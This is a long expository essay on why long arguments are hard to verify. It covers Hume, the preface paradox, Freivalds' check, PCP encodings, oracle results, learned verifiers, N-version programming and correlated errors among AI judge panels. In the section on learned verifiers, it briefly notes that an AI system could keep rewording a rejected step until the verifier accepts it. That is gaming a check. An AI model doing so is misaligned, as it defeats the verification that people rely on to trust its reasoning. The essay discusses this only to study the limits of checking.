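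People can disagree about whether an argument has changed the subject. In a well-known puzzle, a teacher announces a surprise test for next week, and a student argues that this is impossible. The test can't be on the last day, because by then everyone would expect it, so it can't be on the day before either, and so on back to Monday. One approach defines a surprise as a test whose date the student cannot prove in advance. Several commentators object that this definition changes the subject and produces a variation of the liar paradox, the puzzle about whether "this sentence is false" is true, and nobody can settle that objection by checking the logic.

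### Small doubts that add up

An argument can have none of these faults and still not deserve belief. Suppose a reader has examined all 100 steps of an argument and is 99% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 200 steps it is 13%. Taking more care with each step only moves the problem to longer arguments. Viteri and DeDeo note that at one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely to have failed than not.

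Without assuming that errors are independent, the reader can conclude very little about the whole argument. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances for the separate steps, but here that sum is 100%, which rules out nothing. The chance that all 100 steps are right could be anywhere from 0 to 99%. It is 99% if the steps are always right or wrong together, perhaps because they all depend on the same reading of a law. It is 0 if exactly one step is always wrong, as with the statements "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. The sum is informative only when it is small. To be 95% sure of all 100 steps without assuming anything about how errors are related, she would need an average error rate of no more than 0.05% per step.

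The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that all knowledge reduces to probability because people make mistakes, even when applying the certain rules of mathematics. A mathematician grows more confident in a proof each time he goes over it, more confident still when his friends approve it, and most confident when scholars in general accept it. Hume took this gradual growth as a sign that the mathematician's confidence is a matter of probability.

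Hume also argued that nobody is completely certain of the total of a long column of figures. If we shorten the column one number at a time until only two are left, there is no point at which probability turns into certainty. And if every addition were certain, the total would be certain too. He concluded that even the sum of two numbers is only probable. Nelson (2024), in *Hume’s “Of scepticism with regard to reason” and the Degeneration of Knowledge*, finds the argument compelling for knowledge that comes from demonstration, but notes that commentators disagree about whether it also covers truths that people grasp by intuition.

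Hume then went further, arguing that someone who has estimated how reliable her judgment is should also ask how reliable that estimate is, and so on forever. Each new doubt, he claimed, weakens the original belief until nothing is left of it. A common objection is that a second look may show she was more reliable than she thought. The arithmetic is also wrong, because endless reductions need not reach zero. If successive doubts cut her confidence by 10%, then 1%, then 0.1% and so on, it never falls below 89% of its original level.

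*Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* defends Hume by arguing that he was not assigning numbers to propositions. On this reading, each reflection adds links to a chain of ideas, and the longer the chain, the less firmly people believe the idea at its end. This may well be what Hume meant, but it is a claim about psychology and doesn't settle how confident a reader ought to be. Hume said that nobody had ever sincerely held the sceptical conclusion. He thought that after one or two rounds, such reflection becomes so strained that it stops affecting what people believe.

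### Why mathematicians are not more doubtful

Hume's point about long demonstrations is harder to answer than his endless doubts. Formal proofs are complex and fragile, so *Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2019) treats the point as a real difficulty for the view that a correct informal proof must have a formal counterpart. Avigad looks for an answer in the ways mathematicians make their reasoning robust.

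One answer is that a conclusion may not depend on a single chain of steps. Suppose it is supported by two independent chains of 50 steps each, and either is enough. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance that both contain an error is (1 − 0.99^50)², or 16%, compared with 63% for a single chain of 100 steps. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) makes a similar point with Bayes' rule. Each further chain makes the conclusion more probable, as long as mathematicians are more likely to accept the chain's claims if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

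Viteri and DeDeo tested a version of this answer on 48 proofs written with the proof-checking program Coq and on four human texts. They turned each into a network of claims and simulated a reader whose belief in a claim depends on both the claims that support it and the claims that follow from it. With a 1% error rate per step, belief in the final theorem exceeded 99% for most of the Coq proofs. It was 94% for Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and 91% for Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of philosophy laid out like a geometry book.

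These figures describe a reader's confidence, which could be misplaced. Viteri and DeDeo had no collection of invalid proofs for comparison, but they point out that a flawed theorem may also have many reasonable consequences, which could lead mathematicians to believe it just as firmly.

The 37% is the chance that every step is right, but the conclusion may be true even if a step is wrong. Lamport's data suggest that 61% of flawed mathematics papers have true conclusions. If the same share held for flawed 100-step arguments, the chance of a true conclusion would be about 75%. It could be much lower for an argument with a surprising conclusion.

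### Believing each step but not the whole

In 1952 the mathematician Raymond Wilder apologised in the preface to a textbook for the errors it must contain. He presumably had good reason to believe each statement in the book, or he would have changed it. He also had good reason to believe that at least one of them was false. A 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections. D. C. Makinson quoted the apology in 1965 and drew from it the *preface paradox*. If it is rational to believe each of two claims, it seems rational to believe both together. Applying this principle repeatedly would make it rational for Wilder to believe that his whole book was correct, even though it was also rational for him to believe that it was not.

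A reader who has approved all 100 steps of an argument is in the same position. Henry Kyburg rejected the principle, initially because of lotteries, where one can reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose but not that all of them will. He accepted that a rational person's beliefs may be jointly inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why, if inconsistency is tolerable, philosophers should bother to resolve a paradox, which is just a small set of plausible claims that can't all be true. It suggests Kyburg might reply that inconsistency matters less when it is spread over many beliefs.

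Another reply replaces belief with degrees of confidence. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, gives the usual diagnosis that a justified belief can carry a small risk of being false, and that these risks add up when one combines many beliefs. Wilder could then be 99.9% sure of each statement and still expect an error somewhere. This fits well with how risk grows in long arguments, and I don't think he needs to give up any particular statement.

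Schechter adds a case that this reply does not cover. Someone starts from one justified belief and competently makes an extremely long series of simple deductions. In probability theory, a claim that follows from a single premise is at least as probable as the premise, so no risk should accumulate. But Schechter argues that this person should suspect a slip somewhere and not believe the conclusion. One objection, inspired by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is that such self-doubt undermines only her belief that she is justified, not her belief in the conclusion. Schechter still concludes that no deductive inference is completely secure. Distinguishing the two beliefs would not help someone deciding whether to act on the conclusion, since she can't tell whether she has made a slip.

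### What a checker has to read

To find these faults, a checker has to choose what to read according to the fault she is looking for.

| Fault | What she has to read | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A term changes meaning | Every use of the term, with its definition put in its place | A change that comes in through a synonym |
| Two claims rest on each other | The dependency graph, which shows what each claim relies on | A dependency that the author did not state |
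| A case is missing | The list of cases and the reason for thinking it complete | A consideration that nobody has listed |
| The pieces do not fit | All the places where pieces meet or draw on the same resource | A conflict that appears only when many pieces are combined |
| The argument is for a different claim | The original question next to the conclusion | A difference hidden in a definition |
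| Small doubts add up | All the essential steps, with an estimate of the doubt about each | A common cause of error in many steps |

A program can find every loop in a dependency graph, but somebody has to draw the graph first. Viteri and DeDeo drew one for Wiles's proof by hand, using only the connections Wiles states. Their graph has 142 claims and is sparser than the Coq networks, partly because an author writing for people doesn't mention common lemmas every time he uses them. A loop that passed through one of these unmentioned uses would not show up in the graph.

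Checking how the pieces of an argument fit together can take a long time, since twenty pieces make 190 pairs. Checking pairs is also not always enough. Each time zone is consistent with its neighbours, but counting the hours all the way around the world puts the date off by a day. Comparing the conclusion with the original question may take only a minute, so it makes sense to do that first. To find missing considerations, a checker can list what she expects the argument to cover before she reads it, so that the author's list does not limit hers.

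## What an error-spreading encoding needs, and why prose does not supply it

A random sample of an ordinary argument usually misses a single bad step because the error sits in one place. The encoding behind the PCP theorem spreads such an error over the whole text. Rūsiņš Freivalds's simpler test for checking matrix multiplication spreads errors in a similar way and is short enough to work through by hand.

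### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of A by those in a column of B, pair by pair, and adding up the results. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the product has a million entries, and the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose someone claims that a matrix C is the product AB, but exactly one entry of C is wrong. A checker who recomputes one entry at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error.

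Freivalds' checker instead tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 columns and writes a list r, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Multiplying a matrix by r adds up the columns whose coins came up heads, so she never has to compute AB. The two results always match if C is correct, and differ at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere.

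Here is a small example, in which C has 51 where it should have 50:

```
A = 1 2    B = 5 6    AB = 19 22    C = 19 22
    3 4        7 8         43 50        43 51
```

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The error is in the second column, so the test detects it whenever the second coin comes up heads. If a row has several errors, they may cancel out, but the chance of detecting an error is still at least half. This is because, once every coin except the one for a particular wrong entry has landed, the two possible results of that coin give different discrepancies for the row, and at most one of them can be zero. After 20 independent trials, the chance of missing the error is less than one in a million.

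This works because the claim is algebraic. If the columns of C are correct, every sum of those columns is correct too, so one comparison can test hundreds of columns together. The rule is also fixed, so everyone who multiplies correctly gets 50. But nobody can add half the steps of the horse proof together to get a single step that is valid only if every step in that half is valid.

Freivalds' checker reduces calculation much more than reading, since each trial uses all of A and about half of B and C. To reduce reading as well, the author has to write out extra information in advance. He could list the sum of every possible selection of his numbers, so that changing one number would change half of the sums. But 1,000 numbers have 2^1000 such sums, far too many to list.

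Polynomials spread errors with much less text. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d places. The author can find a polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through his 1,000 numbers and write out its values at 100,003 points, using remainders after division by the prime 100,003 to keep the values small. If he changes even one of the original numbers, he gets a different polynomial, so more than 99% of the values change.

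### What the encoding takes as input

Besides the text it encodes, the PCP encoding needs a formal claim and a fixed program that checks proofs of such claims. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* treats a system of logic as such a program, which takes an assertion and some evidence, runs in a reasonable time, and accepts or rejects.

The author runs the program on his proof and records the run in a table, with one row for each moment and one column for each place in the computer's memory. Each entry depends only on the entries in the same column and the adjacent columns one row earlier. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova explain in *An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization* that one can therefore check the whole table by checking every window of two rows by three columns. The program determines which windows are allowed.

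The next stage turns these small constraints into algebra. For example, the constraint "x is 1, or y is 0, or z is 1", where each variable is 0 or 1, fails only if x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0. The expression (1 − x) · y · (1 − z) equals 1 in that case and 0 in all others. The record is correct if every such expression equals 0.

The checker can now combine constraints at random, much as Freivalds' checker combines columns. If even one expression is not zero, a random sum of them is non-zero at least half the time. She doesn't have to work out each expression, because a sum of polynomials is another polynomial, and she can find its value from a few entries in the text the author has prepared. She also has to read a few more entries to confirm that they all fit together as a genuine encoding. This sketch leaves out most of the difficulty of the real construction, but it shows where the formulas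 are needed.

To use an error-spreading encoding, an author needs a finite record of a fixed computation and a formula for each small constraint on it. This requirement is a bigger obstacle than the length of the encoded proof. Early versions were enormous, but *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* mentions later ones that are longer than the original proof only by a factor that grows with a power of the logarithm of its length.

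### Encoding the words of an argument

An author could replace each letter of the horse proof with a number and encode the numbers with a polynomial as above. A reader could then recover every letter of the original even if a few entries of the encoded proof were damaged. Compact discs and QR codes use codes of this kind, which is why a scratched disc can still play perfectly.

Testing whether an encoding's entries fit together can't show whether the argument is correct, because every text has an encoding, sound or not. An encoding that passes the test may be a perfect copy of a false proof. The encodings of a sound argument and a flawed one would differ almost everywhere, but the reader has only one of them, and nothing in it marks the differing entries as wrong.

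A false proof in the PCP format could also pass a test of the code alone. Checking the constraints exposes it. To write such constraints for the horse proof, the author would need a formula that takes the letters of a step and gives zero if the step is valid. If he translates the proof into a formal language, the rules of that language supply the formula, but then the encoding protects only the translation (discussed in a later section). Nobody has such a formula for ordinary English, and competent readers do not agree on what its output should be.

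### Human judgement as a black box

People can judge a step without having a formula for validity. Computer scientists model this ability as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question in one step without showing how it got the answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* treats human judgement this way to study debates between AI systems. An ideal oracle, which always gives the same correct verdict on a given step, would provide a fixed local rule. Could an author then rewrite an argument so that a checker needs to ask only a few questions?

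The author cannot make an error spread across the steps of an argument if the box's answers could be anything. Suppose an argument has N steps, all valid, and the author adds as much explanatory text as he likes. The checker reads all of it, asks the box about at most q steps, and accepts the argument because it is sound. However she chooses her questions, she asks about at least one step with probability at most q/N.

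If a box rejects that step but gives the same answers as before about all the others, the author can submit the same text, and the checker will notice the difference only if she asks about that step. She therefore accepts the flawed argument with probability at least 1 − q/N. For 20 questions and 999 steps this is 98%, the same as when she read 20 steps at random, so the extra text has not helped.

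She could ask in a single question whether all 999 steps are valid, but a human expert would have to read every step to answer it. In the PCP format, she can use the formulas to combine constraints without checking each one. Without formulas, she has to get a verdict on every step before she can add them up.

### What the theorems about oracles prove

Researchers have studied this limit since the PCP theorem was new. A result *relativises* if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same black box, whatever the box contains. The PCP theorem does not relativise, and Arora and Safra described their 1992 version as non-relativising.

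Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, proves a strong form of this. He constructs a box such that, for any fixed number k, some claims about the box have proofs that are easy to check by reading them in full, but no efficient checker who reads at most about n^k bits of the proof, where n is the length of the claim, can reliably tell true claims from false ones. This holds even if the checker can make as many random choices as an efficient procedure allows.

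Each claim in his proof has the form "the box says yes to at least one string of n^(2k) bits". The author proves such a claim just by giving the string. With n = 10 and k = 1 (the actual proof uses large n), the string has 100 bits, and the checker may read 10. Those 10 bits can take only 1,024 different values, so once her random choices are fixed, she can ask about only a few of the 10^30 possible strings. So there is some string she will almost never ask about. If she would accept a proof when the box says yes to that string alone, she would usually accept the same proof when the box says yes to nothing.

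Fortnow's checker fails because one question is too long for her to read, whereas the checker of an informal argument can read any single step but has too many to read them all. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) studies computations that consult a *random oracle*, a box whose answers are random but stay fixed. It proves that no general method can give such computations *succinct* proofs, which are much shorter and quicker to check than the computation itself, even if the checker can question the author and the proofs only have to stop cheats with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues cite this result for the claim that a checker may have to check every answer. Other researchers have built succinct proofs for some other kinds of oracle, so the limit depends on which kind the computation consults.

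*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) shows that the difficulty also arises with boxes that are not specially constructed. The paper studies interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Without a box, interactive proofs can establish any true claim that a program can settle with a moderate amount of memory, including claims that a puzzle has no solution. The paper proves that this fails for almost all boxes, meaning with probability 1 if coin tosses decide the box's answers. For such a box, some true claims that a puzzle has no solution cannot be established by any interactive proof.

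In a 1992 manuscript, Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani argued that computation with a box lacks *local checkability*, a property of ordinary computation that lets one check a record window by window. According to Impagliazzo and colleagues, the three wrote down axioms for efficient computation from which one can prove exactly the statements that relativise. They then added local checkability as an axiom. It holds only for boxes whose yes and no answers all have short proofs that an ordinary program can check. If human verdicts on steps had such proofs, treating human judgement as a box would cause no difficulty, but the human would also be unnecessary, because a program could check the proofs instead.

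Fortnow disputes this diagnosis. In the model that Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani used, the checker has to write out each question and has room only for very short ones. Fortnow lets her mark the beginning and end of a passage in the proof and ask the box about it. With this change, local checkability holds for every box. The revised model is also closer to how people consult an expert, by marking a paragraph and asking whether it follows. An argument that relies on human judgement can therefore still be checked piece by piece, but somebody has to check every piece, because the argument does not spread its errors.

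Fortnow thinks the missing ingredient is algebra. Suppose a box outputs 1 (yes) for the strings 00 and 11, and 0 (no) for 01 and 10. If x and y are the two digits, the polynomial 1 − x − y + 2xy gives the same answers. It also equals 8 at x = 2 and y = 3, although 23 is not a valid question for the box. Fortnow proves that interactive proofs regain their full power if the box also supplies such extra values. A human expert can't supply them, because a string like 23 doesn't represent a piece of reasoning. Calculating them from ordinary verdicts may require the verdict on every possible question.

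Impagliazzo and colleagues develop this idea by requiring only that a low-degree polynomial can recognise valid proofs. They show that this condition is weaker than local checkability and that arbitrarily powerful boxes can satisfy it. These algebraic methods can therefore still work with a very powerful box, as long as its answers have the right structure.

Designers of cryptographic systems have a similar problem when they want to prove that someone computed a standard function correctly. They often replace the function with one whose algebra suits the proof system. In *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, Chiesa and Liu (2020) prove several impossibility results for natural oracles and consider them strong evidence that this tailoring is unavoidable for certain functions.

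These theorems rule out a general method that would work whatever the experts' verdicts were. They are not about human judgement, which is neither arbitrary nor random. Fortnow warns against drawing conclusions about ordinary computation from random boxes, because the boxes contain a lot of information that can be used to construct hard problems. An encoding for human judgement would have to use some known structure in it, and nobody has yet found any that would work.

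### Certifying a model's verdict

One option is to replace the human expert with a neural network. A trained network consists of fixed numbers and fixed rules of arithmetic, so if it makes no random choices, it always gives the same verdict on the same text. Its run on an argument is therefore the kind of computation to which the PCP encoding applies. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* suggests a use of this kind, in which someone stores data together with a proof that a certain program gives a certain output on it.

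An author could run the network on all 999 steps of the horse proof and publish an encoded record of the run. A reader could then confirm from a few bits of the record that the network had accepted every step, without running it herself or trusting the author to have run it honestly. This could be useful if the network were secret or took a lot of computation to run.

But the record shows only that the network accepted the argument. If the network wrongly accepts the step from one horse to two, the record is still a correct calculation of the network's output, so the encoding has no error to spread.

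A network that judges each step separately would also need to raise very few false alarms. For a sound argument of 999 steps to pass 95% of the time, the network could reject only about 0.005% of sound steps, if its mistakes are independent. A more lenient network would raise fewer false alarms but would probably miss more bad steps.

Because the network is fixed, an author with access to it can also keep rewording a bad step until the network accepts it. He can't prepare for a random spot-check this way, since he doesn't know which steps it will cover. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of being accepted, at least one of 300 would pass about 95% of the time.

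If the human brain performs a computation, there may in principle be a formula for what a particular person would accept. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses a similar argument to reply to people who think that some computations cannot be broken into steps that humans can judge. If ordinary computers can simulate the brain reasonably efficiently, such a breakdown should exist, though it may be far too long to use. But nobody can write down the formula for a person's judgement, and it would have the same limitation as the network. For example, a perfect simulation of the students in the Princeton seminar would have certified a false proof of Grunwald's theorem.

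### Learning a verifier from examples

A certificate of a network's verdict is more useful if there is good evidence that the network is usually right. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies what can be guaranteed about a verifier that learns from examples of natural-language reasoning. Like the trained checker in *Verify to Amplify*, this verifier reads the steps in order and reports the first one it rejects.

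In the simplest version, the training examples are random arguments from some source, each with a label that says it is correct or gives the position of its first bad step. The learner has a set of candidate verifiers and chooses any that agrees with all the labels. A candidate that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of arguments will agree with m random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If there are H candidates, then

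(1/ε) × (ln H + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the chosen verifier has an error rate of at most ε. For a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99%, this comes to about 1,840 examples. Balcan and colleagues also give a bound for some infinite sets of candidates, which grows only with the logarithm of an argument's length.

This is an error rate per argument rather than per step, so long arguments do not automatically weaken the guarantee. But it is an average over the whole source. If 1% of the arguments are careful but have a single fatal flaw, a verifier could miss all of those flaws and still meet the target. The guarantee also assumes that one of the candidates is perfect and that the labels agree with it. If mathematicians had labelled examples in 1885, they would probably have marked Kempe's proof as correct.

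Balcan and colleagues also point out that if an AI system learns which step the verifier rejected, it may replace that step and try again until its argument passes. The revised arguments no longer come from the original source, so the guarantee does not cover them.

They therefore define a *trustable* verifier, which on most problems accepts no faulty argument, wherever the argument came from. The problems must still come from the same source as the training problems. Learning such a verifier requires solutions that are guaranteed to be correct. Suppose that each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all. If there are finitely many possible steps, the learner can treat every departure from those solutions as an error, and the formula above still gives a sufficient number of training problems. But the verifier will then reject a correct argument that was not among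 those solutions. This is a serious restriction for prose, because an author can usually make the same point in many ways.

If each problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees only one, chosen at random, the learner can use a more cautious verifier that accepts an argument only if every candidate verifier that fits the examples would accept it. If the candidates include a perfect one, this verifier never accepts a faulty argument, and with enough examples it accepts most correct arguments on most problems. However, the number of examples needed may grow in proportion to the number of candidates rather than to its logarithm.

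Suppose arguments come in a million kinds, only one of them faulty, and each candidate rejects a different kind. The learner sees only correct arguments, so it can rule out a candidate only by seeing an argument of the kind that candidate rejects. To safely accept even half of the correct arguments, the learner needs a number of examples comparable to the number of kinds.

Balcan and colleagues show that some sets of candidates avoid this problem. Suppose there are 20 possible rules of inference, and each candidate accepts only arguments that use rules from a particular selection. There are about a million selections, but the number of examples needed grows with the number of rules, not the number of selections. The learner approves each rule that it sees in a correct argument and rejects the rest. This is like learning the rules of a formal system, where one can tell which rule each step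 uses, but in prose, authors often leave the warrant unstated.

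## Cross-checks and redundancy as partial substitutes

Nobody knows how to spread the errors in a prose argument over its whole length, but people still catch many mistakes without reading every step. They use *cross-checks*, which test a conclusion or an intermediate result without rereading the steps that led to it. Most are quick, and each works well against some kinds of error but not at all against others.

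### Objections that do not locate the flaw

A *global objection* is a reason to think an argument must be wrong somewhere, without any indication of where. Tao's post on errors in mathematical papers covers three common ones.

The simplest cross-check is to look for a counterexample to the conclusion. One white horse and one brown horse are enough to refute the proof that all horses are the same color, however the proof is written.

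Another cross-check is to look for a parallel argument, in which the same reasoning would prove something false. The student proof that divided Weber's mathematicians went straight from n² = 3x to the claim that 3 divides n. With 4 in place of 3, the proof reads just as well but its conclusion is false, because 4 divides 2² but not 2. So the student's reasoning was incomplete as written, although the claim about 3 is true. The check also works outside mathematics. If a council report recommends closing the library because only a fifth of residents used it last year, the same reasoning would support closing the fire station, since few residents need it in any one year.

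A reader can also look for a hypothesis that the argument never uses. Fermat's Last Theorem is about exponents above 2, and it fails for 2, since 3² + 4² = 5². A proof that never used the restriction would also work for 2, so it must be wrong. This check shows an error only if the reader knows that the theorem fails without the hypothesis. Otherwise the author may have proved more than she claimed.

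Global objections are usually quicker to find than a bad step because the work doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Two horses of different colors refute a proof that all horses are the same color, whether it has two steps or 999, and a reader who knows only the outline of an argument can try it on a different case. But if the conclusion is false, it follows only that at least one step is invalid, and it could be any of them.

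A reader can sometimes locate a bad step by testing intermediate conclusions. The horse proof starts from a true statement about groups of 1 and ends with a false one about groups of 1,000. The reader first checks whether the horses in every group of 500 are the same color. They aren't, so a bad step comes before that point, and she tries 250. Each test halves the range that must contain a bad step, so ten tests are enough to find one among the 999 steps. This works because each statement depends only on the one before it and she can easily tell whether it is true. In most long arguments, the intermediate claims are harder to test.

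The weight a reader should give an objection that doesn't identify a faulty step depends mainly on how likely the objection is to be wrong. In the earlier example, Simpson's counterexample raised a reader's estimate that the original proof was flawed from 10% to only 27%. If she could have checked the counterexample in a few lines and given it only a 1% chance of being flawed, her estimate would have risen to 92%. Starting from 10%, she should side with the objection if its chance of being flawed is below about 11%.

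### Checks on numbers

The easiest way to test a formula is to put numbers into it. The false 2016 identity about primes would have failed the first such test. Tests like this catch errors that affect most cases, or the cases somebody thinks to try, but they miss rare exceptions. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for 40 it gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. Someone who tested Grunwald's rule for every n from 2 to 7 would have found nothing wrong, because the first exception is at 8.

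Physicists also compare units. The time a pendulum takes to swing depends on the square root of its length in metres divided by gravity in metres per second squared, which gives a result in seconds. If someone inverts the ratio, the result is in "per second" and must be wrong. But the formula also contains the factor 2π, which has no units, so the check won't catch its omission. For the check to work, units must be recorded with the numbers. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program supplied figures in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds.

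*Casting out nines* is an old check on arithmetic. It replaces each number with its remainder after division by 9, found by adding the digits repeatedly until one digit is left. For 347 × 58, the numbers reduce to 5 and 4. Their product is 20, which reduces to 2. The correct answer, 20,126, also reduces to 2. A wrong answer of 20,136 reduces to 3, so it fails the check.

The check misses an error only if the error changes the answer by a multiple of 9, so it catches about 8 in 9 random errors. But people's errors aren't random, and swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9. So 21,026 passes, as does 2,126, where someone has dropped a zero. Repeating the check doesn't help, because it gives the same result. A similar check with 11 catches any swap of two neighbouring digits, and the two checks together miss about 1 random error in 99.

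Double-entry bookkeeping builds redundancy into the record. When a firm buys a desk for £540, its bookkeeper enters the amount as a debit in the furniture account and a credit in the cash account, so total debits should equal total credits. If she writes £450 in one account, the totals differ by £90. A difference divisible by 9 often means swapped digits, so she also has a clue to the error. But the totals still match if she misreads the invoice and enters £450 in both accounts, records the desk as stationery, or forgets the purchase. They also match if an embezzler enters an invented invoice as both a debit and a credit.

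### Second proofs and later users

A second proof can expose any kind of error that leads to a different conclusion. If the two proofs agree, the conclusion has more support, but either proof may still be wrong. *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* mentions a result for which Newton gave two proofs. One was wrong, and nobody noticed for more than 250 years. Two proofs that agree can also both be wrong, as Grunwald's and Whaples's were.

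People who use a result also test it. In the blog post *Reliability*, Corfield (2008) answers a mathematician's complaint that the literature is full of mistakes. He points out that when many other results depend on a theorem, people examine its proof closely and often find new proofs. A theorem that little depends on may get no such attention, but its reliability matters less. Corfield wonders whether this reply is complacent. In the comments, the mathematician John Baez says that most mistakes are easy to fix, and that when he spots one, he often sees the fix two minutes later and doesn't write to the author. So even an error that a user finds may stay in the published text.

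Relying on a statement is also a weaker test of it than it seems, because people can use a false statement without ever reaching a false result. A weaker version of the false lemma in Voevodsky's 1992–93 paper was enough for every application, so mathematicians who applied the lemma got true conclusions and would have seen no sign of the error in their work. For a one-off decision such as building a bridge, there may be no later users until it is too late to change the design.

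### Chains and cables

In an 1868 essay, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce advised philosophers to trust the number and variety of their arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. He wrote that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link, but a cable with slender fibres can be strong if there are enough of them and they are closely connected.

Suppose ten independent pieces of evidence are each twice as likely to appear if a conclusion is true as if it is false. Together they favour the conclusion by 1,024 to 1. By contrast, a chain of ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, has only a 35% chance of being right throughout. Many weak but independent pieces of evidence can therefore support a conclusion better than a long chain of steps that are each probably right.

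Peirce's comparison holds if each fibre supports the conclusion without help from the others and they don't all fail for the same reason. If ten witnesses got their story from one newspaper, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the newspaper's report. Or suppose many studies find a drug effective, but they all use the same blood test, which has a 10% chance of making every drug look effective. Then even a thousand studies can't raise the odds that the drug works by more than a factor of 10. Most long arguments are also chains in which some steps have several independent supports, and adding support to one step doesn't make the others more reliable.

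### Programs written separately

Independence is harder to achieve than it seems, as software engineers found when they tried to make programs reliable through *N-version programming*. In this method, separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input.

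Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared every answer with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

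Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied from each other, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem are harder than others, or that testing removes individual slips more easily than common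 misunderstandings.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can show that separately written versions fail independently.

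Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The main mistake was again geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

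Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times, a reduction of about two-thirds. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times, a reduction of more than 99.9%. However, a single program that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the 387 average, and the other 47 programs averaged 173 failures.

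### Panels of AI checkers

Several AI models can also check the same argument, but their agreement may not be independent confirmation, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

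Later measurements in other fields gave similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the correlation between three models' forecasting errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

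If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula says that they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models that judged which of two answers was better. Their three-model panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

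| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Worth how many independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 68% | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five smaller open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Six leading and five smaller models (Hossain and colleagues) | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

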